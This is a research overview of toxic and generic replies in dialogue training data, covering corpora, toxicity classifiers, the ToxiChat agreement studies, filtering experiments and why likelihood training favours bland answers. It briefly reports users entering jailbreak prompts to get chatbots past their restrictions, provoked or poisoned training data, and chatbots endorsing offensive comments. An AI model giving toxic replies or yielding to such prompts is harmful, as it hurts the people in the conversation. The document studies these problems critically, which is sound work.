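# Toxic and generic replies in dialogue training data, and whether filtering or added explanations reduce them

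## What conversational models are trained on

A conversational model is a program that reads the conversation so far and produces the next turn. Nearly all such models now learn to reply from exchanges that people wrote to each other, that paid workers wrote as training examples and, increasingly, that other models produced. Researchers call a collection of training text a corpus. An example in a dialogue corpus usually consists of a context (the earlier turns) and the reply that followed it.

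Conversational models learn two kinds of bad reply from such corpora. Toxic replies are insulting, hateful, threatening or otherwise likely to hurt someone. Generic replies, such as "I don't know", would fit almost any question. Developers have tried to reduce both by filtering out bad examples, replacing them with better replies, attaching written explanations, or keeping the bad examples but labeling them as bad.

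Most of the research concerns open-domain dialogue, which is talk on any subject with no task to complete. A program that books restaurant tables, by contrast, can be judged by whether the booking exists. In *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015) note that goal-driven systems, unlike open-domain chatbots, typically have a measure of performance tied to finishing the task. Developers of a booking system must also list what the system can do and then label conversations to match, which keeps the corpora small. Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues (2019), in *A Repository of Conversational Datasets*, give the example of MultiWOZ, which has 115,424 turns across seven domains. An open-domain model can learn from unlabelled conversations, so its developers can collect them from anywhere people write to each other.

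Early open-domain programs such as ELIZA, from the 1960s, followed hand-written rules. Social media made it practical to learn replies from data. *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media* (Ritter, Cherry and Dolan, 2011) adapted translation software to turn a Twitter post into a reply. The researchers found this harder than translating between languages, partly because many different replies can follow one post. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) trained a neural network to predict the next line of a film from the line before it.

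### Learning from recorded replies

Suppose the context is the question "What do you think of the weather?" and the recorded reply is "Too cold". The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could open the reply, given the context. It then does the same for the second token, given the context and the first token, and so on to the end. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the tokens the person wrote.

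Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise that probability. In practice developers minimise its negative logarithm, called the loss. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, use this standard form, for a context $x$ and a reply $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

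Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_t$ for the reply's $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives "Too" a probability of 0.1 and "cold", after "Too", a probability of 0.2. The reply then has a probability of 0.02 and a loss of about 3.9. If training raises the two token probabilities to 0.3 and 0.5, the reply's probability rises to 0.15 and its loss falls to about 1.9. Training repeats this step over millions of pairs. A long thread supplies many of them, since every turn after the first can serve as the reply to what came before. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

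The loss measures only the probability the model assigns to the recorded reply. It doesn't reward kindness, truth or interest, so the model is trained to reproduce insults in the corpus just as it is trained to reproduce jokes. Vinyals and Le conceded that predicting the next step does not capture what people want from a conversation, which is usually longer-term. The corpus also tends to contain only one reply to a message when dozens would have been suitable, and this mismatch favours dull answers.

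A model's replies depend on how they are generated as well as on its training data. The trained model supplies probabilities, and the developer chooses how to turn them into a sentence. One common method, beam search, extends several partial replies at once and keeps the most probable. Roller and colleagues found that it tends to produce short replies. When they forced one of their models to write replies of at least 20 tokens, without changing the training data, human judges preferred its conversations to those of the unconstrained model by 83% to 17%. Researchers therefore need to keep the generation method fixed to show that better data made replies less bland.

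### The stages of training

Developers usually train a conversational model in stages. Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text, drawn from broad sources. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often with the same loss. Roller and colleagues fine-tuned a model on four small dialogue corpora, which cut its average perplexity on conversations of that kind from 13.7 to 9.0.

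After pre-training, present-day assistants go through further training, called post-training. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order as fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers, optionally followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns from people's judgements of its replies. A related method trains directly on pairs of replies to the same prompt, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Preference pairs can therefore teach a model to avoid a bad reply that the plain likelihood loss would train it to imitate.

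### Where the conversations come from

Film and television subtitles gave early researchers a lot of speech-like text on many subjects. The files seldom mark who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated each line as a reply to the one before. Some lines in a subtitle corpus are not replies, however, because two consecutive lines may belong to the same speaker, to different scenes or even to different shows, as Henderson and colleagues warn.

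Twitter and Reddit solve that problem because they record which message answers which. Both are also enormous, and *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) puts Reddit at about 3.2 billion dialogue turns by July 2018. Their users write in their own words, and some of what they write is abusive. Roller and colleagues add that Reddit threads are group discussions rather than two-way conversations. Most of this material could not be redistributed, so research groups built their own subsets, and two papers that report results "on Reddit" may have trained on different text. As a partial remedy, Henderson and colleagues published scripts that rebuild an identical Reddit corpus each time.

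Researchers have more control over smaller corpora. For *DailyDialog*, Li, Su and colleagues (2017) collected short dialogues from websites where learners practise everyday English, then removed duplicates and conversations among three or more people. The remaining dialogues are tidy and more formal than social media. Other groups paid crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online, to write conversations to their specifications. Some of these corpora each focus on one skill: talking about oneself, showing empathy, or discussing a topic knowledgeably.

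Blended Skill Talk combines all three skills. Smith, Williamson and colleagues built it for *Can You Put it All Together* (2020) by pairing workers and showing one worker in each pair three suggested replies at every turn, partly to keep the conversation from becoming too generic. Three models, each trained on one of the skills, picked the suggestions from the human-written lines in their training data. Workers used a suggestion in about a fifth of those turns. The researchers then discarded conversations in which a speaker wrote fewer than three words per message or a safety classifier flagged text as harmful.

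Since 2023, logs of people talking to chatbots have been another source. Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat by giving people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their transcripts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, ran a website where visitors could try and compare 25 models. These visitors were not quite typical users, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats their conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe the models. For the larger WildChat-4.8M release, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in traffic late in the collection period and excludes everything from September 2024 onwards. Long conversations are also scarcer than the headline figures suggest. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, started with 3,199,860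 non-toxic WildChat conversations and had 199,249 left after processing that included removing those with only one user message.

In these logs, people wrote the prompts but a model wrote the replies, so a new model trained on them imitates an older one. The choice of older model seems to matter. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and the other on 39,000 conversations that users had voted for, all with open models. The first version scored 6.03 on a test of chat quality and the second scored 5.86. The gap is small, and the first set held nearly twice as much text, so reply quality may not explain all of the difference.

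Some corpora are written entirely by machines. To build SODA, Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) took short statements of social common sense, had GPT-3.5 expand each into a two- or three-sentence story, and then had it write the conversation that the story implied. The stories added variety; without them, GPT-3.5 produced dull conversations. Filters for errors, safety and relevance left 68.9% of the conversations. Human judges preferred these to DailyDialog and Blended Skill Talk on nearly every criterion, including naturalness. But people composed the dialogue in those two corpora for learners or for pay, so the judges did not compare SODA with spontaneous talk.

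| Corpus | Size | Who wrote the replies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSubtitles (English, 2018) | 317 million pairs | Screenwriters | Henderson and colleagues |
| Reddit (2015–2018) | 727 million pairs | Forum users | Henderson and colleagues |
| DailyDialog | 13,118 dialogues | Writers of English-practice material | Li and colleagues |
| Blended Skill Talk | 6,808 conversations | Crowdworkers | Smith and colleagues |
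| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations | 25 chat models | Zheng and colleagues |
| WildChat (first full release) | 1,039,785 conversations | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Zhao and colleagues |
| SODA | 1,486,896 dialogues | GPT-3.5 | Kim and colleagues |

### DialoGPT and BlenderBot

Much of the evidence on toxic and generic replies comes from two older chatbots. One is Microsoft's DialoGPT (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which learned from 147 million Reddit exchanges written between 2005 and 2017, about 1.8 billion words. Its developers trained versions with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, some from scratch and some starting from OpenAI's general text predictor, GPT-2. To reduce both kinds of reply, they first removed replies that matched a list of offensive phrases, many forums with a reputation for offensive content, and the blandest replies. DialoGPT therefore does not show how unfiltered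 Reddit data affects a model.

Facebook's BlenderBot, described by Roller and colleagues, is larger and was trained in two stages. Pre-training used 1.5 billion Reddit comments, each with the thread above it as context. The cleaning rules removed bots, links, deleted comments, non-English forums and comments of extreme length, but none targeted offensive language. The models were then fine-tuned on Blended Skill Talk and the three single-skill corpora it builds on, whose crowdworkers were told not to use toxic or biased language. The models have 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. In head-to-head comparisons, judges found the best of them more engaging than Google's Meena by 75% to 25%.

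Later safety studies tested these systems. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tried their remedies on the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot and used DialoGPT for comparison. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, examined both alongside GPT-3, a much larger general model. The two chatbots differ in size, filtering and fine-tuning, so if one behaves better, the comparison alone cannot show which difference is responsible.

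### How today's assistants differ

Some versions of BlenderBot's successor, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), started from OPT, a general-purpose language model, and became chatbots only through fine-tuning. Current assistants are trained in the same order on a far greater scale. Companies often keep their post-training data private, so the clearest evidence comes from open projects such as Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released with all its training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained further on selected text and long documents, and finally used fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family at about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pre-training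 figure.

Conversation makes up little of pre-training. For OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists sources such as academic papers, mathematics, code and Wikipedia, but no separate dialogue corpus. Some pre-training data does come from forums. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) gives Reddit 11.9% of the tokens in a mixture for small research models. Dialogue takes a larger share in fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the Olmo 3 recipe of 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, about one in seven of which comes from WildChat. The recipe also includes sets for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Training then continues on 150,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

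A filter that removes toxic Reddit comments applied to nearly all the conversation DialoGPT was trained on. For a current assistant, it would change only a small part of the pre-training text, and post-training would then reshape the replies. A change to the data that improved a 2020 chatbot may therefore help a current assistant less, have no effect or make it worse. A change that reduces toxicity may also leave blandness as it was or increase it. The question is which changes to the data reduce which fault, and for which models.

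## Toxic replies and how they enter the data

A reply counts as toxic if it is likely to hurt someone in the conversation where it appears. The same words can be hurtful or harmless depending on the remark they answer.

The most obvious kind of toxic reply is a direct insult. Baheti and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answered a complaint about both main American parties by calling Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump "both trash". The reply contains no swear words, so a list of banned words would probably miss it.

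A reply can also offend by agreeing with an offensive message. In another example, a Reddit user wrote that religious people who think God lets them do whatever they want are psychotic, adding a swear word for emphasis. A chatbot replied, "Thank you for saying what I was thinking!" The reply is polite in isolation, but it is contextually offensive because it endorses an insult.

Profanity, on the other hand, can be harmless. If a woman tells a friend that she has passed her driving test and he answers "Holy shit, well done!", he has sworn without insulting anyone.

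Researchers define offensive language differently. Baheti and colleagues count a comment as offensive if it is toxic, rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, whether or not the writer meant it that way. The friend's congratulations would not count. Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*, ran a competition for chatbots that would suit every audience, including children. They therefore chose a broader definition, which covers any use of words common in offensive speech. It includes the congratulations but not the polite thanks for an insult, so two studies that each report a "toxicity rate" may have counted different things.

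### Routes into the data

Most of the conversations that DialoGPT and BlenderBot learned from came from forums. Offensive comments are rare in a random sample of Reddit, so Baheti and colleagues had to search for them deliberately. But if only 1% of DialoGPT's 147 million exchanges had been toxic, the model would have learned from nearly 1.5 million toxic examples.

Chat logs also contain harmful replies that some users deliberately sought. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for seven prompts that people had shared online for getting around a chatbot's restrictions, and found that users had entered them nearly 10,000 times. A toxicity classifier flagged the replies to between 16% and 71% of these attempts, depending on the prompt. Fine-tuning a new model on the raw log trains it to give such replies too.

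Some systems have learned from the public while in use. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day, users had provoked it into posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Users got some of the most notorious posts by telling Tay to repeat what they wrote, so it is unclear how much it had learned. A system that does learn from live conversations takes its training data from anyone who talks to it, and its developers may not find out what it has learned until the public sees it.

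Private messages contain prejudice that people might not post openly, as well as personal details. In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company suspended the chatbot the next month after it produced hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people. Scatter Lab had built it from private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps, which analysed their relationships. In April 2021, the country's privacy regulator fined the company about 103 million won, partly because those people had not properly agreed to this use.

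Someone with a way to add text to a corpus can also plant toxic examples deliberately.

### How classifiers score a text

A dataset of 147 million exchanges is too large for people to read, so researchers rely on toxicity classifiers, programs that score how likely a text is to be toxic. The best known is Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

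To build the classifier, Jigsaw had people label millions of online comments, with three to ten raters for each, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023). It then trained a model to predict the labels. The model gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1, and researchers choose the score above which they call a comment toxic.

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) lists toxicity scores for real comments that moderators had removed. "Honestly fuck you for that" scored 0.93, while a longer comment that called someone's Indian parents losers and used a slur for disabled people scored 0.86. Few readers would think the first comment was worse, so the score is a poor guide to severity.

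Researchers disagree about what the score does measure. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, a score of 0.6 means that six raters in ten called the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, they point out, and no real corpus looks like that. The effect can be large. Suppose a score $s$ is the probability that a text is toxic when half of all texts are. In a corpus where the toxic share is $\pi$, the probability $p$ that the text is toxic follows from

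$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If the score is 0.9 and 3% of texts are toxic, the right-hand side is 9 × 0.031, or about 0.28, so $p$ is about 0.22. Nearly four in five texts with that score would be harmless.

The cut-off therefore matters a great deal, and it varies between studies. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) notes that Jigsaw did not train Perspective specifically on Reddit comments. Its researchers checked the scores against human ratings, then counted only comments scoring above 0.9 for severe toxicity, accepting that they would miss many toxic ones. Other researchers use 0.5 on the general toxicity score.

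Perspective also scores each text without the conversation around it. "Thank you for saying what I was thinking!" gets the same score after a kind remark as after a cruel one. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) partly addresses this by scoring both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, then sorting the pairs into four groups according to which of the two is toxic. This separates chatbots that are toxic without provocation from those that respond to toxic messages with toxic replies. But a polite endorsement of a toxic message would fall into the same group as a calm objection to it.

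Missing context also causes false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flagged counterspeech (replies that argue against hateful remarks) and missed hatred that takes background knowledge to recognize. Perspective also flags African-American English too often, so a filter that relies on it can remove too much text in that dialect.

Other classifiers share some of these weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI's Moderation service sorts text into 13 categories, and the company can change the underlying model without renaming it. Some researchers now use a language model as the judge. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma apply a written policy that defines what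 counts as harmful. Such a judge can take earlier turns as input, so it could in principle recognise when a reply agrees with an insult. Hartmann and colleagues object that the definition then depends on whoever wrote the prompt, and they ask researchers to publish their prompts and settings.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day and offers no help with moving to another tool. Much of the evidence on toxic replies rests on Perspective scores, which researchers won't be able to rerun after that date. The scores were already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues describe one case in which researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, and the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores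 also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts so that later work has a fixed point of comparison.

### Where people disagree

A classifier learns from human labels, and people often disagree about what is toxic. Baheti and colleagues measured agreement among their raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Alpha was 0.42 for whether a comment was offensive and only 0.22 for whether it agreed with an earlier comment. Any two raters gave the same answer on offensiveness 83% of the time, but that figure overstates their agreement because most comments are plainly harmless. Agreement was lower on chatbots' replies than on people's, probably because more of the chatbots' replies made little sense.

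The competition organisers got less agreement when they asked seven annotators in the United States, Europe and Asia to rate 1,290 answers to toxic messages. Agreement was 0.1 on a similar scale, barely above chance. The organisers attributed this to cultural differences, but the instructions may also have contributed. They contained no examples, and the lowest grade covered bad grammar and excessive length as well as failure to discourage toxic behaviour.

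In a follow-up test, annotators compared chatbots' answers with the answers people had originally given. The human answers had all passed a commercial toxicity detector and a filter for 320 swear words, but annotators still flagged 7.8% of them as toxic or likely to encourage the user's bad behaviour. The annotators disagreed too much for the exact figure to mean much, but the result suggests that automatic checks miss replies that people object to once they see the message being answered.

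### How much of the data is toxic

The best-documented figures on toxicity come from chat logs. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's Moderation service on six collections. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues did the same in *ShareChat* (2025) for conversations that people shared publicly from five commercial chatbots between April 2023 and October 2025.

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Toxic user turns | Toxic replies | Reported by |
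|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 0.01% | 0.02% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Dolly | Experts | 0.00% | 0.04% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Open Assistant | Crowd contributors | 0.53% | 0.45% | Zhao and colleagues |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who shared conversations | 0.16% | 0.28% | Zhao and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a model-comparison site | 3.08% | 4.12% | Zhao and colleagues |
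| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 6.05% | 5.18% | Zhao and colleagues |
| ShareChat | Users of five chatbots who shared conversations | 2.9% | 3.2% | Yan and colleagues |

Commissioned datasets contain almost no flagged text, while logs of real use contain a few per cent. ShareChat and ShareGPT have lower rates than WildChat, which may be because people chose which conversations to publish and presumably left out embarrassing ones. The LMSYS-Chat-1M figures come from a sample of 1,000 examples and could be off by about a percentage point.

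The Moderation service classed 88.5% of WildChat's toxic user turns as sexual, so most of them were not insults or threats, and removing every flagged turn would mainly remove erotica.

The choice of classifier also changes the result. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user turns and the Moderation service flagged 6.05%, but they overlapped on only 3.73%, about a third of all the turns flagged by either. Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one tool had flagged and judged most of them to be toxic, so each tool misses much of what the other finds. In ShareChat, which chatbot has the highest share of flagged replies also depends on the tool. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies and 3.7% of Grok's, whereas the Moderation service flagged 3.1% and 6.3%. Yan and colleagues caution that the collection includes only 946 conversations with Claude.

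In April and May 2023, WildChat's chatbots produced toxic turns at a higher rate than its users did. The chatbots' rate fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update OpenAI released that month. A log's date can therefore affect its toxicity as much as its source does. On all five platforms in ShareChat, users with more toxic messages also received more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Yan and colleagues conclude that toxic users elicit toxic replies, although a subject such as sex or violence could raise both scores.

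Forums vary more than chat logs. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used Perspective to score several thousand pairs of comments and replies from five political forums on Reddit, and 19.4% scored above 0.5. Political forums are more heated than most, so that figure should not be generalized to Reddit as a whole.

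### Agreement with offensive comments

A conversational model learns how people respond to one another, which the share of toxic texts in a corpus doesn't measure. Baheti and colleagues studied those responses by building ToxiChat, a set of 2,000 Reddit threads from May to October 2019. They drew half the threads from Reddit at large and half from forums known for offensive content. In each half, they picked 500 threads at random and another 500 whose last comment a classifier had marked as offensive. They had DialoGPT and GPT-3 each add a reply to every thread.

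Five crowdworkers read each thread, marked every comment as offensive or safe, and recorded whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each earlier comment. Two votes out of five were enough for a label of "offensive" or "agree". This threshold is low, but the combined labels closely matched those of a careful in-house annotator on 40 threads.

Reddit users agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they replied to but only 13% of the safe ones. These threads were not typical of Reddit, so Baheti and colleagues also ran classifiers over 5 million other threads, and again found agreement about three times as common after offensive comments. They suspect that Reddit users avoid replying to an offensive comment unless they share its view. A model trained to predict the recorded replies learns only how the people who replied behaved, because the data doesn't include those who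 read a comment and moved on.

The chatbots DialoGPT and GPT-3 had learned a weaker form of this tendency, and both were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

ToxiChat also shows the limits of the block list of offensive phrases that DialoGPT's developers used. The workers judged 179 of the model's 2,000 replies offensive, but only 3.35% of those, or about six, contained a word or phrase on the researchers' profanity list. The rest were insults without profanity or agreement with someone else's insults. Profanity was more common in the offensive replies from GPT-3 (39.6%) and Reddit users (66.5%). GPT-3 also gave more offensive replies, 389 in all, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the block list. About a quarter of DialoGPT's replies also made no sense in context, which may have made some of them harmless.

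### Training on "safe" replies

If a word list is too crude, a better classifier might choose better training data. Baheti and colleagues tested this idea. They used the ToxiChat labels to train one classifier for offensiveness and another for agreement, then ran both over 5 million Reddit threads and kept only confident predictions. With the results they fine-tuned two copies of the 345-million-parameter DialoGPT. One copy learned only from replies labelled safe. The other learned only from replies that were both safe and neutral, meaning that they neither agreed nor disagreed with the comment before. (They also tried control tokens, which label replies instead of removing them, with weaker results.)

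Each model then replied to 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment, and the classifiers scored the replies. For some models, two annotators and an adjudicator also judged the replies to 250 threads.

| Model | Offensive (classifier) | Agrees (classifier) | Offensive (people) | Agrees (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, unchanged | 29.6% | 13.8% | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| DialoGPT, safe replies | 16.0% | 18.4% | not tested | not tested |
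| DialoGPT, safe and neutral replies | 18.2% | 9.0% | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| BlenderBot | 19.6% | 24.2% | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 41.0% | 18.6% | not tested | not tested |

Training on safe replies nearly halved the offensive ones, but agreement with offensive comments rose from 13.8% to 18.4%, probably because the filter selected for politeness and polite replies are often agreeable. Most Reddit comments are harmless, so a reply like "I know, right?" is usually safe and passes the filter. A model trained on many friendly replies like this and few hostile ones becomes friendlier to everyone, including people who make offensive comments. Choosing replies that were neutral as well as safe removed the agreeable examples, and agreement fell to 9.0%.

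BlenderBot fits this explanation. Its developers fine-tuned it on courteous conversations between crowdworkers, and human judges found it the least offensive and the most agreeable of the four models they rated. It often began replies to offensive comments with phrases such as "I know right?"

Only the classifiers measured the rise in agreement after training on safe replies, because the human judges did not rate that model. The agreement classifier was also weak. On ToxiChat's test threads, its F1 score for agreement with the preceding comment, which combines the share of cases it found with the share of its findings that were right, was 0.41 out of 1. It tended to mistake agreement for neutrality, so it may have made the model trained on neutral replies look better than it was. The human judges found a smaller improvement for that model, from 21.2% to 17.2%, a difference of ten replies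 out of 250. They also judged 23% of its replies implausible in context, so some of its neutrality may come from misunderstanding the conversation.

It is also debatable how much harm the agreement does. Of the Reddit replies in ToxiChat that agreed with an offensive comment, crowdworkers marked 91% as offensive. The judges were more lenient with BlenderBot. They found that 26.0% of its replies agreed with the offensive comment but only 13.6% of all its replies were offensive, so at least 47% of the agreeing replies were not judged offensive. A chatbot that sympathises with someone who is angry about dating has not necessarily endorsed what he said about women. A developer who wants to reduce contextually offensive replies needs to measure agreement separately and check what the model is agreeing with.

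### Adding Reddit data to a newer model

Cima and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 that had already been trained to follow instructions. It is larger and more recent than DialoGPT. They asked it to act as a forum moderator and write a brief, respectful response to each of 128 toxic comments. They scored the responses with Perspective and counted those above 0.5 as toxic.

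The unmodified model gave no toxic responses. A version fine-tuned on 500 examples of counterspeech gave 0.8% (one response). When the researchers also fine-tuned on several thousand ordinary exchanges from political forums, 19.4% of which had scored as toxic, the share rose to 13.3% (17 responses).

Cima and colleagues considered whether the model was imitating the person it was answering. They gave some versions ten earlier comments by the same user, which should have made imitation easier. But among the versions trained on Reddit data, toxic responses were less common with those comments (7.6%) than without them (9.9%), so the researchers attributed the toxicity to the fine-tuning corpus. The Reddit-trained versions were also the only ones whose responses had moved closer in style to the toxic comments.

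A few thousand forum exchanges were enough to weaken the effect of the model's instruction to be respectful, although the task was narrow and replying to abuse invites abuse more than ordinary chat does. Cima and colleagues did not repeat the experiment without the toxic exchanges, so the rest of the Reddit data may account for part of the increase.

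## Generic replies and why models prefer them

A reply is generic if it would fit very many contexts. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Google's Meena, illustrates this with two replies to "I love tennis". "That's nice" would suit dozens of other remarks, while "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" would suit very few.

Their crowdworkers judged first whether a reply made sense and then whether it was specific to the conversation. To show why specificity matters, the researchers built a chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". The crowdworkers rated 70% of its replies sensible and none specific, compared with 62% sensible and 39% specific for DialoGPT.

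People give generic replies too. In the same study, 97% of human replies made sense, and the average of the human scores for sense and specificity was 86%, so only about 75% were specific. Replies like "okay" and "that's nice" keep a conversation moving. They become a fault when a chatbot gives them much more often than people do, or when it could have given a better reply.

### What counts as generic

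A reply's length is a poor guide to whether it is generic. "Federer" is a one-word answer to "Who's your favourite player?", but it would make no sense in most conversations. "That's a really interesting question, and I think it depends on the person" is thirteen words long and could follow almost any question.

"I don't know" is sometimes the best reply available. If a user asks whether a particular pharmacy opens on Sundays and the model can't check, "I don't know" is better than invented opening hours. The reply is generic, but it is only a problem if the model also gives it when asked about, for example, its favourite film.

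Evasive replies avoid a sensitive remark by declining or changing the subject. They can be generic, such as "Let's talk about something else", or specific, such as "I won't help you read your sister's messages". Some developers write canned evasions as a safety measure.

Other replies are harder to classify. "Yes" fits countless questions, but it tells someone who asks "Are you coming on Friday?" exactly what they wanted to know. "It's great that you love tennis!" fits only a conversation about tennis, but the same pattern would work for any hobby and adds nothing. Many replies fall in between. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) lists several answers to a remark about the film *Metropolis*. "I love this film so much" would suit thousands of films, while a compliment to its director would suit only a few. Given such cases,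 it is unsurprising that Meena's raters agreed on specificity only 66% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30 for specificity, compared with 0.42 for whether a reply made sense.

A program can estimate how generic a reply is by looking at the messages it follows in a corpus. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, use entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. For a reply $t$ that follows messages $s_1, s_2, \dots$:

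$$H(t) = -\sum_i p(s_i \mid t)\,\log_2 p(s_i \mid t)$$

Here $p(s_i \mid t)$ is the share of the reply's appearances that come after message $s_i$. A reply that appears eight times, each time after a different message, has an entropy of 3 bits. A reply that follows only one message has an entropy of 0. This measure can miss generic replies because it counts only the messages a reply followed in the corpus. A vague sentence that appears once scores 0, even if it could have followed many other messages. About 87% of the utterances in DailyDialog also score 0.

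Giving generic replies is also different from giving similar replies to the same prompt. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) separates two tests. In the first, a model gives one reply to each of many conversations, and in the second, it gives many replies to the same conversation. A model that says "I don't know" to everyone fails the first test. A model that compares time to a river every time someone asks for a metaphor about time fails the second, but its reply isn't generic, because "Time is a river" would make no sense as an answer to "I love tennis".

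### Why the most probable reply is often dull

Most messages have many good replies. Suppose 98% of people who are asked "What did you do at the weekend?" describe something specific, with their answers spread evenly over 1,000 replies, and the other 2% say "Not much". Each specific reply has a probability of 0.098%, so "Not much" is about 20 times as probable as any of them. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly and always picks the most probable reply will say "Not much" every time, although only 2% of people did.

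The same thing happens with other questions, and the most probable reply is often the same one. Probability is split among the specific replies that suit a message, and those replies change from one message to the next. A reply that suits any message gets some probability every time.

Generic replies are also common in the data. Wu and colleagues found that the most common replies in dialogue corpora consist mostly of very frequent words, and that each is used to answer many different messages. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) observed in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* that models tend to give safe, commonplace replies such as "I don't know" regardless of the message.

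Wu and colleagues also analysed why having many possible replies makes dialogue harder to learn than translation. They split the loss for a reply $y$ to a message $x$ into two parts. Writing $W(y)$ for the set of words in the reply, regardless of order:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(W(y) \mid x) - \log p(y \mid W(y), x)$$

If a message has $K$ different recorded replies, the model does best by matching each word's probability to how often it occurs across all of them. This favours common words such as "film" over rarer ones such as "background". The highest probability the model can give to any one reply also shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/K$, so the messages with the most varied replies are the hardest to learn from.

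The second part concerns ordering the chosen words. For replies that aren't generic, Wu and colleagues argue that this part depends almost entirely on which word orders are common in the language, and hardly at all on the message. The model therefore learns to write grammatically but learns little about the message it is answering. Their derivation assumes that the words in a reply are independent and that all replies are equally long, so it suggests an explanation but doesn't prove it.

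*Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018) reviews three other proposed causes. Some researchers blamed maximising the probability of the reply given the message. Others pointed out that the models had no source of variation, and added a random input. Jiang and de Rijke object that this produces variety by chance and leaves the underlying model unchanged. A third group thought the message had too little influence on the reply, and strengthened the part of the network that looks back at the message.

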